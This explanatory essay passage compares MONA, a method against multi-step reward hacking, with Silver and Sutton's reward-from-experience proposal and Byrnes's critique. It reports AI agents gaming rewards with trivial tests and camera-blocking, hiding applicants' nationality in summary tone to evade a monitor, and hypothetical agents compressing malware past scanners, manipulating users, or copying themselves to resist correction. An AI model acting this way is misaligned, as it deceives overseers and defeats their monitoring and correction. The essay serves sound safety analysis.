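where *f*ₜ is the overseer's approval. The agent can still learn to take steps that pay off later, but only if the overseer expects them to.

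In the example with the tests, suppose the overseer checks only that each test is correct, and doesn't notice when the tests are too easy. With illustrative scores and γ = 1, the two methods treat the first step differently:

| Tests the agent writes | Score for the tests | Later score for the patch | Total in ordinary training | Total that MONA uses for the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 1 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 1 |
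| Too easy | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Ordinary training favours the easy tests. MONA gives the agent no reason to prefer them, even though the overseer missed the problem. If she had noticed even a little of the problem and given the easy tests a score of 0.9, MONA would favour the thorough ones, while ordinary training would still favour the easy ones by 1.9 to 1.6.

MONA is designed to change which policy is best, unlike the potential-based bonuses of Ng and colleagues, which leave the best policy unchanged. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an ordinary agent has an incentive to influence all its later situations and rewards. A MONA agent has an incentive to influence only its current situation and reward. That reward includes the overseer's approval, so the agent can still gain by making a bad step look good.

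### Three tests of MONA

In each experiment, MONA and ordinary reinforcement learning used the same rewards for each step. The only difference was whether later rewards also counted toward earlier steps.

The first experiment used a programming task much like the example. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, wrote ten tests for a short Python problem and then a solution. Another model scored the tests for correctness but ignored how much they covered, and the solution's reward depended on how many of the tests it passed. With ordinary training, the agent learned to write correct tests that were trivial to pass, such as tests that all expected the same answer. Averaged over ten runs of each method, it earned more reward than the MONA agent but did worse on a separate set of high-quality tests.

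In the second experiment, the agent rewrote simulated loan applications without the applicant's nationality, then decided from the rewritten text whether to grant each loan. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that the applicant's cash flow predicted the correct decision 70% of the time and nationality always did.

The MONA agent scored about as well as the data allowed without using nationality. The ordinary agent scored higher while receiving almost no penalties, because it had learned to hide applicants' nationalities in the tone of its summaries. One applicant, for example, earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. When the application described her as Welsh, the summary praised her low debt-to-income ratio. When an otherwise identical application described her as English, the summary warned that she had very little money left over. Changing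 applicants' nationalities greatly reduced the ordinary agent's score but did not affect the MONA agent's.

The experiment doesn't show that the monitor's penalty taught the agent to hide its reasoning. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty, rewarding the agent for mentioning nationality, and it still hid the information. They think the model already tended to avoid the subject before training.

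The third experiment, Camera Dropbox, used a grid with two blocks, a hole and a camera. The agent earns 1 for each block it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 for each step. The camera is meant to end the task when it detects the first block going in, but if the agent first blocks the camera's view with one of the blocks, it can push both into the hole. If the intended solution takes 10 steps and the hack takes 30, the intended solution earns 1 − 0.10 = 0.90 and the hack earns 2 − 0.30 = 1.70. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera, but the MONA agent didn't.

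These results show that judging steps isn't enough to prevent multi-step hacking, since the ordinary agents received the same step scores and still cheated. It also matters whether later rewards can reinforce the steps that set up the cheating. But the researchers built all three environments to contain a hack that increased reward, and the two that used language models had only two steps. The results therefore provide little evidence about how often MONA would help in a real product, or how well it would work on a task with a hundred steps.

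### When the overseer's foresight is poor

In Camera Dropbox, the overseer's approval came from a value function for an agent that already behaved as intended. To imitate a worse overseer, the researchers added random errors to this approval. The MONA agent usually still solved the task when the errors were small, but with larger errors it often failed unless it could learn from the actual rewards for the next few steps (*M*) and from approval after that. A larger *M* made up for poor foresight but also made the hack more likely. Even with large errors, the researchers could find a value of *M* that gave good performance without hacking.

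A consistent bias would do more harm than these random errors. If an overseer always overrates tidy-looking tests, an agent trained with MONA will learn to write them, regardless of what they check. MONA also can't prevent one-step hacks, such as a program that recognizes each test and returns the expected answer. Farquhar and colleagues therefore advise developers to keep each step small enough that the overseer can evaluate it and that it can't do unacceptable harm by itself. They admit that this may severely restrict a very capable agent.

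Showing the overseer what happens next can improve her foresight, but it can also bring the problem back. In a variant of the loan experiment, the researchers based the approval of each summary on the decision a fixed copy of the model made after reading it. The agent learned to write summaries whose tone pushed the copy towards decisions based on nationality.

Even a better forecaster could cause trouble. If the overseer asked a prediction market how well a summary would score, traders might spot the hidden nationality and correctly forecast a high reward, and she would approve the summary without knowing why it worked. At the extreme, an overseer who waits for the final reward and passes it back to each step recreates ordinary reinforcement learning. The step labels in *Math-Shepherd* would likewise not qualify as MONA's approval, because they come from completing each solution and checking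 the answer.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) returns to the grid experiment and considers approval that a model has learned. It treats how far approval can depend on outcomes as an open problem, because MONA's guarantees may weaken as that dependence grows.

This conflicts with the hindsight ratings that Liang and colleagues tested. Rating advice after its result is known reduces the reward for false claims, but it also rewards whatever led to a good result, including steps the evaluator doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues prefer foresight, combined with other methods for catching single-step deception. Hindsight seems better for a short conversation about a television, where the buyer can easily check the result, but the case for foresight is stronger when an agent takes many steps and can interfere with the evidence.

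### What MONA gives up

A MONA agent will almost always earn less measured reward than an ordinary agent, because it doesn't try to maximize the total. This can improve the real result when the measure is faulty, as in the programming experiment, but it makes the result worse when the measure is perfect. In the second game of AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo's 37th move looked like a blunder to top players, who later recognized it as brilliant. MONA would probably not have reinforced that move, because an expert overseer would not have foreseen its value.

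MONA thus keeps part of the limit that Silver and Sutton want to remove. Its agents can still surpass their overseers, but they won't learn good strategies that their overseers can't recognize as good.

In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised developers to improve their monitoring first, and did not recommend MONA for the systems of the time. They proposed it for later agents that might learn to avoid the monitors. For example, an agent trained to make money might begin sending ransomware, and a scanner might catch the malicious code. If developers then trained the agent against the scanner in the ordinary way, it could learn to compress the code so that the scanner missed it. A MONA agent would have no reason to learn this, even if the overseer had never thought about compression, because compressing the code wouldn't seem more useful to her. But MONA removes only the incentive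 that comes from reinforcement learning, so a model that had acquired bad tendencies in some other way could still carry out a long plan.

### Rewarding outcomes and repairing the reward

Silver and Sutton accept that a single measurement is a poor guide to what a user wants. They propose a system with two levels. At the lower level, the agent learns to maximize a reward computed from measurements of the world. At the upper level, the user's feedback changes how the system computes that reward.

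Suppose a user asks an assistant to improve her fitness. A neural network takes in the request, her conversations with the agent and the data from her wearable device, and produces a reward based on her heart rate, sleep and steps. In its simplest form, this could be a weighted sum:

reward = *w*₁ × (fall in resting heart rate) + *w*₂ × (extra sleep) + *w*₃ × (extra steps).

At the lower level, the agent tries different advice and learns which advice raises this sum. At the upper level, the system adjusts *w*₁, *w*₂ and *w*₃ to make the user more satisfied with the results. If the weight on steps is too high, the agent may keep urging her to walk until her knees hurt. When she complains, the system lowers the weight, and the agent learns to give different advice.

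This arrangement needs little human judgement. Over twelve weeks, the device would measure each of the three quantities once a day, giving 252 measurements, while the user might report her satisfaction only twelve times.

Silver and Sutton also see this as a safety benefit, because developers don't have to write a perfect reward in advance if users can correct errors as they appear. In a well-known thought experiment, an AI system told to make paperclips uses up the Earth's resources. The essay suggests that signs of human concern could change the reward before that happened. They also expect learning from the physical world to slow AI development, since a drug trial, for example, takes time however capable the agent is.

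They acknowledge that agents working alone for long periods would give people fewer chances to intervene, that such agents might be harder to interpret, and that the correction isn't guaranteed to work perfectly. They don't discuss how the slowness of the physical world can also delay the correction. If a drug's side effects take a year to appear, the person who should correct the reward has to wait a year.

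### Can the agent influence its own correction?

Steven Byrnes, who works full-time on making reinforcement learning agents pursue what people intend, responded in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025). His main argument can be set out in five steps:

1. Training favours whatever raises the agent's reward.
2. In the two-level proposal, the reward depends on measurements and on the user's feedback.
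3. A capable agent can influence both without doing what the user wanted.
4. If the agent is also good at planning, it can foresee that people might correct it or switch it off, and can act to prevent this.
5. Therefore, the correction may fail once agents become capable enough for it to matter most.

Byrnes imagines an agent that is rewarded for the number of steps its user walks and attaches her fitness tracker to a paint shaker. If it is rewarded for her Spanish exam results, it could bribe the examiner. If the reward includes her satisfaction, it could pressure her into saying she is satisfied.

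The fourth step is that a correction can come too late. Developers currently train an agent, watch what it does, and change the reward if they dislike the result. Byrnes expects this to keep working for a while. But an agent chooses its plans using its value function, and the real reward corrects that function's estimates only after the agent has acted. By then, the agent may already have copied itself to another computer or edited its own reward.

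He also doubts that the upper level adds much protection. Suppose it can choose among many combinations of a hundred measurements. If a capable agent could exploit every combination in what he calls a "100-dimensional snake pit", choosing cleverly among them wouldn't help.

The third step has the best evidence. Chatbots trained on the approval of simulated users learned to deceive them, and OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o that flattered real users. The fourth step is a prediction about agents that plan much better than the ones in these experiments. Byrnes supports the snake pit claim with examples rather than a proof, and he thinks a safe reward function probably exists, although nobody has found one.

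Byrnes's objection applies most directly to agents like the one Silver's company plans to train without human text. He says today's language models take most of their behaviour from human text, so their apparent kindness is some evidence of how they will act. He doesn't say the same of agents that learn almost everything from reward.

In a podcast that Byrnes quotes, Silver said that a system with the overall goal of supporting human well-being would change course when people showed distress, but he didn't claim to have the answers and called for much more research. Byrnes replies that an agent could also raise its reward by manipulating the signs of distress. Sutton, who answered the post on X, had asked in a talk whether fear of AI systems that "don't even exist yet" reflects the systems or the people who fear them. Byrnes points out that Sutton's own essay makes detailed predictions about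 agents that don't exist yet.

A commenter on the post suggested that developers may have to solve reward hacking anyway before agents can become extremely capable. Byrnes agreed that existing methods could correct the lying and cheating of models such as OpenAI's o3, but he, Silver and Sutton have in mind agents that rely much more on reinforcement learning. In a follow-up, *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), he argues that the rewards of such agents will be code, which can't express a goal as flexibly as ordinary language. Developers can already write a rubric in ordinary language and have a model apply it, which weakens this point. But the agent could still learn to exploit that model's mistakes, and Byrnes doubts that using AI systems to supervise others will help much with future agents.

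Byrnes doesn't side with MONA either, because he finds it too limiting. Like Silver and Sutton, he thinks highly capable agents will probably need long-term goals. He also notes that both groups describe agents that find effective strategies people don't understand. Silver and Sutton present this as the main attraction of learning from experience, while the MONA researchers treat it as the danger.

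For now, the safer choice depends largely on whether someone can notice a mistake and undo it. If a fitness assistant's advice makes a user's knees sore, the user will soon report it and can rest, so correcting the reward afterwards is reasonable. An agent that can transfer a company's money or change its own monitoring needs approval before it acts, even if this rules out some good strategies.

### The choice that no measurement makes

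The blog post *Experience Is More Than Reward* (2026) notes that the two-level proposal also leaves open which signal should dominate when two conflict. This would be a problem even if the agent never cheated and every sensor was accurate.

Suppose the fitness assistant can recommend either a run before work or a regular bedtime with an evening walk. The table shows made-up results after three months. One point equals a fall of 2 beats per minute in resting heart rate, 20 extra minutes of sleep a night or 1,000 extra steps a day. Heart rate and steps each get half of the weight not given to sleep.

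| | Morning runs | Regular bedtime and evening walks |
|---|---|---|
| Resting heart rate | 6 beats lower (3 points) | 2 beats lower (1 point) |
| Sleep | 20 minutes less (−1 point) | 40 minutes more (2 points) |
| Daily steps | 3,000 more (3 points) | 1,000 more (1 point) |
| Reward if sleep has 20% of the weight | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| Reward if sleep has 60% of the weight | 0.6 | 1.6 |

The recommendation changes when the weight on sleep passes 40%. A weight of 20% makes sense if the user is training for a race, and 60% makes sense if she drives for a living and has been struggling to stay awake. The same person could be in both situations, and a more accurate heart-rate monitor wouldn't help her decide which matters more.

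An agent that learns from monthly results could also give her different advice from one that learns from quarterly results, because resting heart rate may change slowly. If sleep has 35% of the weight, morning runs win after three months by 1.60 to 1.35. Suppose that after one month, resting heart rate has fallen by only 1 beat per minute with the runs and not at all with the regular bedtime, while the other figures are the same. The regular bedtime then wins by 1.03 to 0.79.

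Someone also has to decide whose outcomes count. If her alarm wakes her partner at half past five, his lost sleep doesn't appear in her data.

The user's feedback can help set the weights, but the user may answer differently when tired on a Monday morning than after just finishing a race. Judging steps also requires setting weights, because an expert who approves the morning runs in advance has implicitly decided how much lost sleep they are worth.

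In the loan experiment, the researchers made this kind of choice openly. Their data rewarded decisions based on nationality, but they ruled such decisions out even though this made the agent less accurate. They could not have derived that rule from the data.
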